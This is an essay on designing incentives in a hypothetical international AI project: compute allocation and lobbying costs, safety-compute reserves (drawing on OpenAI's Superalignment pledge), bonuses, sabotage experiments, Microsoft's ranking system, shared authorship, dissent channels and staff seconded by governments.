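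Jerry Tworek, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, wanted to study how a model could keep learning from new data without forgetting what it knew. People close to him said that OpenAI's leaders turned down his requests for more compute and staff, and that this ended in a stand-off with Pachocki, the chief scientist. Pachocki disagreed with Tworek's approach and thought OpenAI's existing designs were more promising. Tworek left in January 2026.

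Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, denied that the company was neglecting long-term research, saying it still took most of the company's compute and investment, with hundreds of projects that staff had started themselves. Both accounts could be accurate, since a company can spend most of its compute on research and still give little to ideas that its chief scientist dislikes. The dispute also doesn't show which of the two men was right about the science.

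Tworek could at least leave for another company. If a joint project had absorbed all the leading developers, a researcher in his position would have nowhere else to take the idea. If the project had two or more teams with their own compute, the researcher could ask a second person, unless one central leader approved every team's experiments.

### The cost of lobbying

One person familiar with OpenAI's research told the Financial Times that work outside the central teams "becomes increasingly political". Economists use the term "influence costs" for the effort people spend trying to sway a decision when they could be doing their jobs. In an AI project, this would include writing pitches, courting executives and choosing the most flattering results to show them.

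These costs can be large compared with the compute at stake. Suppose the leaders have 15 units to award to one of three teams, and each team's chance of getting them equals its share of all the lobbying. Measure the lobbying by the compute that a team would give up to avoid doing it. If n teams compete for a prize worth V, no team can do better by changing its effort once each spends

V × (n − 1) ÷ n²

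With three teams competing for 15 units, each team spends 15 × 2 ÷ 9, or about 3.3 units' worth of effort, for a total of 10. Some of that effort is useful because leaders learn from a well-argued pitch, but they could probably learn as much from far less effort.

Teams waste more effort competing for compute when they might be closed. Meyer, Milgrom and Roberts argued in *Organizational Prospects, Influence Costs, and Ownership Changes* (1992) that the threat of decline and layoffs creates extra influence costs in organisations with several units. If the losing teams in the example also lose their jobs, and each team would give up another 15 units to avoid this, the stake rises to 30 units. The three teams then spend 20 units' worth of effort competing for 15 units of compute.

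Meyer and colleagues found that organisations with a single focus would largely avoid these extra costs, which counts in favour of an integrated team. A project that keeps several teams can reduce them by leaving less to its leaders' discretion. If the leaders could award only 5 units in each round, the three teams would spend about 3.3 units' worth of effort on lobbying in total. The leaders could also make these awards on a few fixed dates and refuse to discuss them at other times. But if they stop listening altogether, they will also miss some warnings and good ideas.

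### Releasing compute in stages

A project can also hold back part of each team's compute until the team passes a gate. Suppose the leaders release 45 of the 90 units at the start of the round and keep the other 45 for the last three months. Each team then starts with 15 units and can earn another 15 by passing its gate.

If the teams can pass separately, each gets its second tranche as soon as its own model passes. This rewards careful work only if the tests are good. If they are poor, it rewards speed, and a team may submit a weaker version of its model, pass easily and then train the model further. The checkers should therefore test the model again after any large addition of compute.

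Alternatively, no team receives its second tranche until all three have passed. A team that skimps on safety work then delays everyone. The second tranche is 15 units a month across the three teams, so if one team needs two extra months, the project holds back 30 units, 20 of which would have gone to the two teams that passed on time. Those teams therefore have a good reason to lend the slow team engineers and to ask early whether it is in trouble.

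A common gate also gives every team a reason to want the checkers to say yes. A team that finds a fault in a rival's model may prefer to keep quiet or tell the other team privately, because reporting it would delay its own compute too, which wouldn't happen under separate gates. The checkers would face pressure from all three teams, and probably from the leaders, so the checkers need compute and jobs that don't depend on the answer they give.

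A team can also hold up the rest on purpose. One that is falling behind may welcome a delay that stops its rivals from pulling ahead, and a national team might delay in order to win a concession on something else. Several changes would make this less tempting:

- While they wait, the teams that have passed can use the chips for tests and small experiments. Only large training runs have to stop.
- After a fixed period, perhaps six weeks, those teams receive their second tranche anyway, while the team that failed stays on its first.
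- The checkers publish the list of tests at the start of the round but keep the questions secret, so nobody can fail because the requirements changed late.
- The project gives the failing team's unused compute to the checkers, or to people helping with the repair. If the other two teams divided the 15 units, each would gain 7.5 from the failure and have less reason to help.

The six-week limit shouldn't apply while the checkers are still finding out whether the other models share the fault.

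### OpenAI's 20% pledge

A reserved share means that the project sets some compute aside for safety before it divides the rest. The best-known attempt was a public promise by OpenAI on 5 July 2023, when it announced a Superalignment team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. The team had a four-year plan to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date" to the work, as quoted in Laptop Mag's *A year ago today, OpenAI launched a bold four-year plan* (2024).

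OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team the following May. In a Fortune report, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) cited about six people familiar with the team who said that it never received anything close to 20%. It got a much smaller amount through the company's ordinary compute budget, which executives reviewed every quarter. Researchers could also ask for "flex" compute for new projects between reviews, but executives routinely refused the team's requests. The team published some research, including a paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the lack of compute held back its more ambitious ideas.

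OpenAI didn't respond to Fortune, so these accounts come from one side. Five sources said the problems grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman and the company then rehired him, but another said the team had struggled from the beginning. When Leike resigned, he wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked him and said the company needed to keep strengthening its safety work to match each new model.

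The promise was also vague. One of Kahn's sources said nobody ever told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or perhaps 1% or 2% for three years and most of the total in the last. According to Tech Brew's 2026 summary of a New Yorker investigation, the team received about 1% to 2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware. On the loosest reading, OpenAI could have given the team about that little for three years and still claimed to be keeping its promise.

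OpenAI moved the team's remaining members, about 25 people, elsewhere in the company. In *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes considered the case for spreading safety researchers through the research division, though he thought critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority. Researchers who work alongside the builders may find it easier to fix a model during training. But without a separate safety budget, it is much harder to tell whether spending on safety has fallen. This objection is stronger for a checking team, which is supposed to be independent of the builders, than for researchers who invent new safety methods.

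### What makes a reserve binding

The project first has to define the reserve so that two accountants would calculate the same number. A percentage of current compute is better than a fixed amount. If a project's compute doubled every year, a reserve fixed at 10 units would fall from 10% of the total to 5% after one year and 2.5% after two. OpenAI's promise would also have shrunk as a share of a growing total, since it covered only the compute the company had secured by July 2023.

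The project then needs to record how much compute the checkers actually receive. Counting GPU-hours isn't enough, because an older chip does less work in an hour. If the checkers are allotted 10 units but get the GPU-hours for them on chips half as fast as the builders', they receive only 5 units. The standard training job for comparing countries' machines would also measure this difference.

Checkers need most of their compute in the weeks before a gate, when the builders also want every chip. A project could supply the full 10 units over a round and still leave the checkers short if most of those units came in the quiet months. The checkers should therefore get priority on the chips in the weeks before a gate. The builders will schedule around this if they know it in advance.

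Someone also has to be responsible for the reserve. According to Kahn's sources, Sutskever was the only member of the Superalignment team with enough influence to argue successfully for its compute, and he didn't return to work after Altman's rehiring. A reserve that depends on one senior person's influence can be lost when that person leaves. In a joint project, the head of the checking team should answer to the board and be able to use the reserve without asking anyone who runs a building team. When the head leaves, the post and its powers should pass to a named successor.

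The owner will still need help if the compute doesn't arrive. Hastings-Woodhouse proposed a formal channel through which technical staff could dissent on safety, with a surrogate speaking for them so they could stay anonymous. She wanted the channel to resolve complaints, not just record them. A complaint about missing compute would suit it because the project could check most of the facts against its meters.

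Finally, the project should publish how much of the reserve the checkers used and what they used it for. The public learned about the Superalignment team's shortage ten months after the promise, too late to help the team, and only from people who spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. Hastings-Woodhouse suggested quarterly reports on dangerous abilities, and these could include the compute figures. If the project doesn't want to reveal its size to a rival, it could publish only percentages.

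Publication also makes relabelling easier to catch. When a project must spend a certain share on safety, its teams have a reason to call ordinary work safety work. Making a model follow instructions more reliably, for example, makes it both safer and easier to sell. A reserve that belongs only to the checking team is easier to police than one that covers all safety research, because the project can check who ran a job instead of arguing about what it was for. The building teams would use their own 30 units for their safety research.

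These rules have little force if the only consequence of a shortfall is an embarrassing report. An automatic penalty would give them more. If the checkers had received only 3 of the 5 units of compute due by the middle of the round, no team could start a large training run until the checkers got the other 2. Builders who took the checkers' compute would then delay their own large training runs.

### Closing a team without punishing its members

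Down-selection frees a lot of compute, and the rules for reallocating it affect how the teams behave beforehand. If the project closes one of the three teams and splits its 30 units between the other two, each gains 15. A second-placed team would gain the same amount by coming first in the strict ranking, so both remaining teams would have good reason to exaggerate the third team's faults. If the freed compute goes to a shared training run instead, neither gains an advantage from the closure.

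The members of the losing team need a reason not to fight the decision. In the lobbying example, the threat to their jobs raised the stake from 15 units to 30. Guaranteeing them comparable jobs inside the project removes that part of the stake and halves the effort wasted on lobbying. The project could also leave the losing team a few units for several months so that its members could finish their experiments and write down what they had learned. Otherwise the remaining teams might repeat its failures without knowing it.

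However, a job offer may not be enough. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), a former OpenAI employee, Campbell, testified at a 2026 trial that the company told her in late 2024 it would close its AGI Readiness team. Members could look for other jobs at OpenAI, but she saw no opportunity to do the work she cared about, and she left. Researchers who believe in an approach may not want to spend the next three years on the one chosen over it. Letting them continue their approach on a small scale would take few resources and might keep the project's best sceptics from leaving.

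Companies can also sell a unit that no longer fits. Meyer and colleagues used influence costs to explain why companies tend to sell their weak units, often to firms already in a related business. A joint project could hardly do this, because the buyer would get a team that knew how to build frontier models, and the sale would amount to a breakout that the project had approved.

The project should also agree at its founding on rules for closing teams. *Influence Costs, Structural Inertia, and Organizational Change* (Schaefer, 1998) presents a model in which lobbying against change costs an organisation more when its prospects are better. This fits the common view that organisations often don't change until a crisis threatens their survival. A well-funded joint project with promising models could therefore find it especially hard to close a team, and waiting for a crisis would be very dangerous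 if frontier AI were the cause. At the founding, nobody knows which teams will lose, so every member has some reason to agree to generous terms for them. Once the rankings are known, the leading team will want to keep the compute, and the government behind the weakest team will probably refuse to discuss closure.

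## Rules for promotion, pay and credit

Even if a project gives each of its three teams 30 units of compute, whatever their results, the teams can still race each other. If the engineers who build the best model get the bonuses and the senior jobs, they have a personal reason to finish first.

The earlier example of two evenly matched teams gives a rough limit on safe bonuses. In that example, neither team gained by skipping tests, even if the other did, as long as enmity was below about 0.43. Suppose that everyone keeps their salary, the winning team also gets a bonus, and a disaster leaves both teams with nothing. With a bonus of 75% of salary, the losers get 1 ÷ 1.75, or 57%, of what the winners get, so enmity is 0.43. A larger bonus could start a race. If half of the flaws come to light only after the project has paid the bonuses, the limit falls to about 21% of salary. The project could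 raise the limit again by waiting two years and paying the bonuses only if nobody has found a serious flaw by then.

Leaders have less control over fame and job offers. The engineer who led the winning training run could probably move to a much better-paid job, while one who spent the same year looking for faults might have little to show an employer.

### Ranking people against each other

In 1981 the economists Edward Lazear and Sherwin Rosen showed that an employer can get as much effort by paying prizes for rank as by paying for output, at least from workers who don't mind risk. Ranking workers is often easier than measuring their output, since a manager may know who did better without knowing by how much. Ranking also cancels out luck that affects everybody, such as a fault that slows every team's chips.

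But workers can also rise in a ranking by making others look worse. *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics* (Lazear, 1989) argues that narrower pay gaps reduce this behaviour when rewards depend on how workers compare with each other. People in a research project would be more likely to keep a useful training method to themselves, answer a request for help a week late or review a rival's work too harshly than to delete a rival's code.

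Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm (2007), in *Tournaments and Office Politics*, measured this kind of sabotage in an experiment with 160 students. In groups of eight, the students spent 30 minutes printing form letters and addressing the envelopes by hand. Some earned $1 for each letter, adjusted for quality. Others earned the same plus a $25 bonus for the best worker in the group. In a further set of groups, pay and the bonus depended on the average of the marks given by the experimenter and all seven rivals, so students could gain by marking each other down. A postal worker with no stake in the result also counted and graded the envelopes.

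| How students earned money | Letters finished | Quality-adjusted count by the postal worker | Quality-adjusted count by rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay per letter | 13.7 | 11.1 | 11.7 |
| Bonus for the best, experimenter's marks count | 14.8 | 12.3 | 11.3 |
| Bonus for the best, rivals' marks count too | 12.3 | 9.6 | 7.6 |

The bonus raised output a little when only the experimenter's marks counted. When rivals' marks counted too, students credited each other with about two fewer letters than the postal worker did, and they finished fewer letters than students with no bonus to win. Only 60% of them expected the others to report their work correctly, against nearly 90% across the whole experiment. This expectation statistically accounted for the entire fall in quality-adjusted output. But the students answered that question at the end of the session, so their answers may partly reflect how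 it had gone.

If teams red team each other's models and a team's prize depends partly on the marks it gives a rival, that team gains by exaggerating faults, and careful builders may stop trying because they expect unfair reviews. Rival teams can still look for faults, but somebody with no stake in the ranking should decide how serious each one is.

*Sabotage in Tournaments* (Harbring and Irlenbusch, 2009) tested prizes of different sizes. In each group of four students, one acted as the employer and, in each of 30 rounds, chose how to pay the other three, who each chose how hard to work and how much to sabotage. Each unit of sabotage reduced each rival's output by one unit. With the largest gap between the winner's and losers' pay, students put in about 21 more units of effort than with equal pay, but also about 8 more units of sabotage. Sabotage by the two rivals therefore reduced each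 student's output by about 16 more units, and output rose by only about 5, which was not statistically significant. Paying everybody more raised effort without raising sabotage.

Letting all four players exchange messages helped much more than a bigger prize. Average sabotage fell from 9.5 units to 4.4, and output rose from 15.4 to 34.7. Employers chose equal pay in 60% of rounds when they could talk to their workers, and in 29% when they could not. But the benefits for effort and sabotage disappeared in the last round, when nobody had a future relationship to protect. A project should expect a similar loss shortly before it closes a team.

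Both experiments used students and small sums. Researchers who have worked together for years may treat each other better, but a career is worth far more than $25. The little evidence from outside the laboratory is consistent with the experiments' results. Harbring and Irlenbusch cite a survey in which workers helped their colleagues less when promotion incentives were strong. They also cite a study of football, in which teams took more shots at goal and received more yellow cards after a rule change increased the reward for winning. Carpenter and colleagues note that the teams scored no more goals.

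### Why Microsoft dropped its curve

Microsoft ran this kind of contest among its own staff. In the version it introduced for its 2011 reviews, managers rated employees from 1 (the best) to 5, with a target for how many people could get each rating, according to the human resources association SHRM. A manager whose engineers were all excellent therefore still had to rate a few of them as underperformers. The rating determined each person's pay rise, bonus and shares, and people rated 5 got none of these.

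Kurt Eichenwald wrote in Vanity Fair that every current and former Microsoft employee he interviewed considered the ranking the company's most destructive process. East Idaho News' *Microsoft Revamps Employee Evaluation* quotes a former developer from his article, who said the ranking made employees compete with each other instead of with other companies.

In November 2013 Microsoft abolished the ratings and the curve. Lisa Brummel, its head of human resources, told GeekWire that the company had designed the old system for individual performers in separate divisions. Microsoft had just reorganised itself by function instead of by product, and it wanted teams to work together on faster releases. "A forced distribution wasn't getting at the teamwork principles," she said. Managers could now divide a fixed budget as they saw fit. They would consider each employee's own work, how well they used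 other people's ideas, and what they contributed to others' success.

This doesn't prove that the curve caused Microsoft's problems, since the company was also changing its structure and its chief executive. Jack Welch, who made such rankings popular when he ran General Electric, replied that a company that wants teamwork can grade people on it. The new system has a weakness too, because giving managers more discretion gives employees more reason to spend time impressing them, much as OpenAI's researchers had to lobby executives for compute.

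Microsoft removed its quota of low ratings but still promised its best people very good pay. The quota is the part of the old system that a joint project should avoid most. If every team must give some low ratings, a strong engineer is safer in a weak team, and the checking team would struggle to recruit the excellent people it needs.

### Paying for work that is hard to measure

Even without a ranking, pay can pull people away from safety work. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, use schools to explain why. Teachers who are paid according to their students' test scores will spend more time on the tested skills and less on encouraging curiosity or teaching writing. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in South Carolina who gave students the answers to a state test to improve her rating.

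Capability scores are easy to measure, but it is much harder to tell whether an engineer has made a model less likely to deceive people. Suppose an hour spent on either task is equally useful to the project, but the promotion board sees the full effect of work on the score and only a fifth of the effect of work on deception. An engineer who cares only about promotion will then spend all their working time on the score.

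The project could multiply the reward for visible safety results by five, but those results would depend heavily on luck, and engineers would concentrate on whatever the board could see, such as passing a well-known test. Alternatively, it could cut the reward for the score to a fifth, so that both kinds of work pay the same. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, weaker rewards for an easily measured task are generally better when the competing tasks are hard to measure, and in some cases the best contract is a fixed salary.

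Their model also implies that the easily measured tasks should go in one job and the rest in another. An engineer whose only task is to make training software run faster could earn a bonus for speed. People who choose training data or decide how to correct a model's behaviour should get mostly fixed pay, because their work affects both capability and safety. The checking team should get fixed salaries that match the builders' total pay, or its best members will leave to build models.

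Holmstrom and Milgrom found that employers should restrict outside work most when performance on the job is hardest to measure. Checkers' work is hard to measure, so the project could forbid them to advise or own shares in companies that will sell the models, even if it allows the engineers who tune the software to do both.

Builders make hundreds of small choices that affect safety, and a separate checking team can't make those choices for them. The project therefore needs rules for promoting builders that don't depend mainly on scores.

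### Boards, bonuses and credit for help

When team leaders decide promotions, they will usually favour people who helped the team win. Promotion boards drawn from other teams would reduce that bias, and an engineer who delayed a release to fix a fault might be judged more fairly by board members whom the delay hadn't affected. But board members from a rival team could hold back the team's best people. Outsiders would also know less about the candidates, so they might rely on reputation or on the capability scores. A board of checkers and members of unrelated teams would avoid the rivalry, but it would still need written evidence from people who had worked with each candidate.

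The board could give credit for finding faults and for helping a rival team, the second of which resembles Microsoft's criterion of contributing to others' success. Counting faults would be a mistake, because a tester who needs ten for a promotion will look for ten small ones, and a builder could leave an easy fault for a friend to find. A checker who spends six months examining a sound model should not lose out for finding no faults. The project could judge checkers partly on how many planted flaws they catch, which gives them a record even when the real models are good.

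If credit for help depends on confirmation from the team that received it, two teams can agree to praise each other. The project could limit each team to a few acknowledgements per round, so that praising somebody who did little would leave fewer for others who did more. The limit would probably reduce false praise more than it reduced real help, but some useful small favours would go unrecorded.

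A bonus shared by the whole project gives teams less reason to hurt each other. *Equal Pay for Unequal Work* (Bose, Pal and Sappington, 2010) uses a theoretical model to show that committing to equal pay within a team can remove the incentive to sabotage teammates, even when their abilities differ. The drawback is that each person's effort hardly affects a shared bonus. If 3,000 people share €30 million when the project meets its goal, each gets €10,000. An engineer whose extra work raises the chance of success by 0.1 percentage points gains €10 on average, while the staff together gain €30,000.

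The condition for paying the bonus matters even more. If it depends on releasing a model, somebody who reports a serious fault could cost every colleague €10,000. The teams would no longer be racing each other, but they would all want the model released. The bonus should instead depend on how released models behave over the following years, and the checkers should not receive it at all.

### Moving between building and checking

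Rotating staff between building and checking would give some checkers recent experience of building models, which they need. Builders who had spent a year looking for faults would also probably introduce fewer. The project could encourage people to move by requiring a period in checking before anyone takes a senior building job.

However, a checker may be lenient with a team whose leader could become her next manager. The earlier rule against checkers reviewing models they helped to build wouldn't prevent this, because it only covers their past work. The project could also bar checkers from joining any team they had reviewed in the previous year.

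These two rules together create another problem when there are only three building teams. Suppose an engineer leaves Team A and spends a year reviewing the models of Teams B and C. She can't join either of them, so she returns to Team A knowing its rivals' methods and weaknesses. Expecting to return also gave her a reason to judge their models harshly. The project could send her to a shared training run or a research group instead. Otherwise, rotation would spread each team's methods, which would reduce secrecy and make the teams' mistakes more alike. Keeping about half of the checking team permanent would limit both effects.

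### Shared authorship

The ATLAS collaboration at CERN lists all its members as authors of every paper it publishes during their time in the collaboration, usually in alphabetical order (*Large publishing consortia produce higher citation impact research*, 2019). According to the German research integrity website Wissenschaftliche Integrität, large collaborations do this because results depend on the people who build, calibrate and run the detectors as well as those who analyse the data.

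An AI project could list everyone who worked on a model or tested it as authors. Testers' names would appear beside the lead designer's, and nobody would get on the list by finishing a few weeks earlier. Unlike a bonus, authorship also stays with people when they leave.

But employers still want to know who did what. IUPAP (2008), the international physics union, reported that long author lists had made publication records a poor guide to individual merit in particle physics. *A Thousand Invisible Cords Binding Astronomy and High-Energy Physics* (2007) argued that the problem is manageable because members of a collaboration know who contributed what and employers can ask them. This works less well for people applying to another field. *Multidisciplinary Science in the Multimessenger Era* (2025) noted that many astronomers judge colleagues by their number of first-author papers, and members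 of large collaborations may have none.

Shared credit can also favour people who are already well known. *Large Teams Overshadow Individual Recognition* (2025) estimated how likely each author of a paper was to receive the most credit for it. Seniority predicted recognition better than being the main contributor did, and junior scientists were at a particular disadvantage in large teams. If this held in an AI project, shared authorship would stop the teams from competing for credit but give much of it to their leaders. ATLAS set up a task force on individual recognition in 2013 and 2014, so its members evidently thought the author list wasn't enough.

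The project could keep an internal record of who did each piece of work, including tests that found nothing, and let people show an approved version to future employers. Employers would find it harder to check an AI engineer's work than a physicist's by asking colleagues, because the engineer's colleagues may have promised not to discuss it.

### Protecting people who object

An engineer who thinks a training run is dangerous may stay silent because her manager decides whether to promote her. The dissent channel Hastings-Woodhouse proposed would help by keeping objectors anonymous. She based it partly on the process at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where a three-person panel, ideally from outside the objector's chain of command, reviews each case and the objector can appeal. She noted that retaliation sometimes happens even at agencies that forbid it.

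Anonymity may not last in a small team, because colleagues can often guess who raised a technical objection. The project could therefore have an outside board make the objector's next two promotion decisions, whether or not the objection was right. Some people might object just to escape a hostile manager, but this seems tolerable because the board could still refuse to promote them.

Hastings-Woodhouse suggested changes to American whistleblower law, but international organisations generally have immunity from national courts in employment disputes. CERN's staff, for example, take such disputes to a tribunal run by the International Labour Organization. The founders of a joint project would have to write similar protections into its rules, because its staff might otherwise have no court to hear their complaints.

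### Staff on loan from governments

These rules have much less effect on staff on loan from governments. An engineer on loan for three years keeps her job at home and expects to return to it. Suppose the project offers her a yearly bonus of 20% of her salary, or 0.6 of a year's salary in total. If pleasing her ministry would earn her a promotion with 10% more pay for the remaining 27 years of her career, that is worth 2.7 years' salary. The project can't match this without paying bonuses so large that its own staff would start racing each other again.

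A government that lends a researcher to the project may want her to be honest and careful, in which case the loan does no harm. But it may also want her to bring home a training method, defend the national team's model or keep quiet about a fault in it, and the project would find it hard to tell what the government wanted.

Many physicists on ATLAS are employed by other institutions, mostly universities. This generally works because the universities and the collaboration both want good published physics. Governments funding a secret AI project would have more reason to pursue aims that differ from the project's.

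The United Nations tries to protect its staff from such pressure. Its charter forbids them to take instructions from governments and requires member countries to respect this. But the UN has also employed people on loan from governments, and they can be vulnerable. Vladimir Yakimetz, a Soviet official on loan to the UN Secretariat, applied for asylum in the United States in 1983. The UN let his contract expire at the end of that year, although his supervisors had rated his work highly. The UN's own tribunal rejected his complaint, and in 1987 the International Court of Justice found no grounds to overturn that decision.

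The European Commission borrows national experts, usually for up to four years. Their home employers continue to pay their salaries, while the Commission pays them an allowance and requires them to act only in its interests. The Commission gets specialised knowledge cheaply, and the experts take home a better understanding of how it works. But they still depend on their home employers for their salaries and for the jobs they will return to.

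Weapons inspection is a closer comparison for a checking team. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN commission that looked for banned weapons in Iraq relied heavily on experts lent and paid for by governments. In 1999 newspapers reported that the United States had used the commission's work to spy on Iraq, which badly damaged trust in the commission. Its replacement employed its inspectors as UN staff. Direct employment couldn't stop an inspector from secretly helping a government, but it gave inspectors an employer whose interests didn't depend on one country.

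A joint project could likewise directly employ the people in its most sensitive jobs: the checkers, those who can copy weights and the members of promotion boards. It would give them long contracts that stay in force during a dispute with their home governments. Staff on loan could work on data, experiments and adapting finished models, but would not review a model built by their own country's team or by its closest rival.

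This would make governments less willing to lend their best people, and a small country with only a few experts might refuse to lose them to permanent jobs abroad. It would also weaken one of governments' main reasons for taking part, which is to have staff of their own who understand the models well enough to advise them. Governments could still send observers to the gates, with full access to the evidence but no vote. An observer would probably report home on everything she saw, but the project would know that from the start and could limit what she took away.
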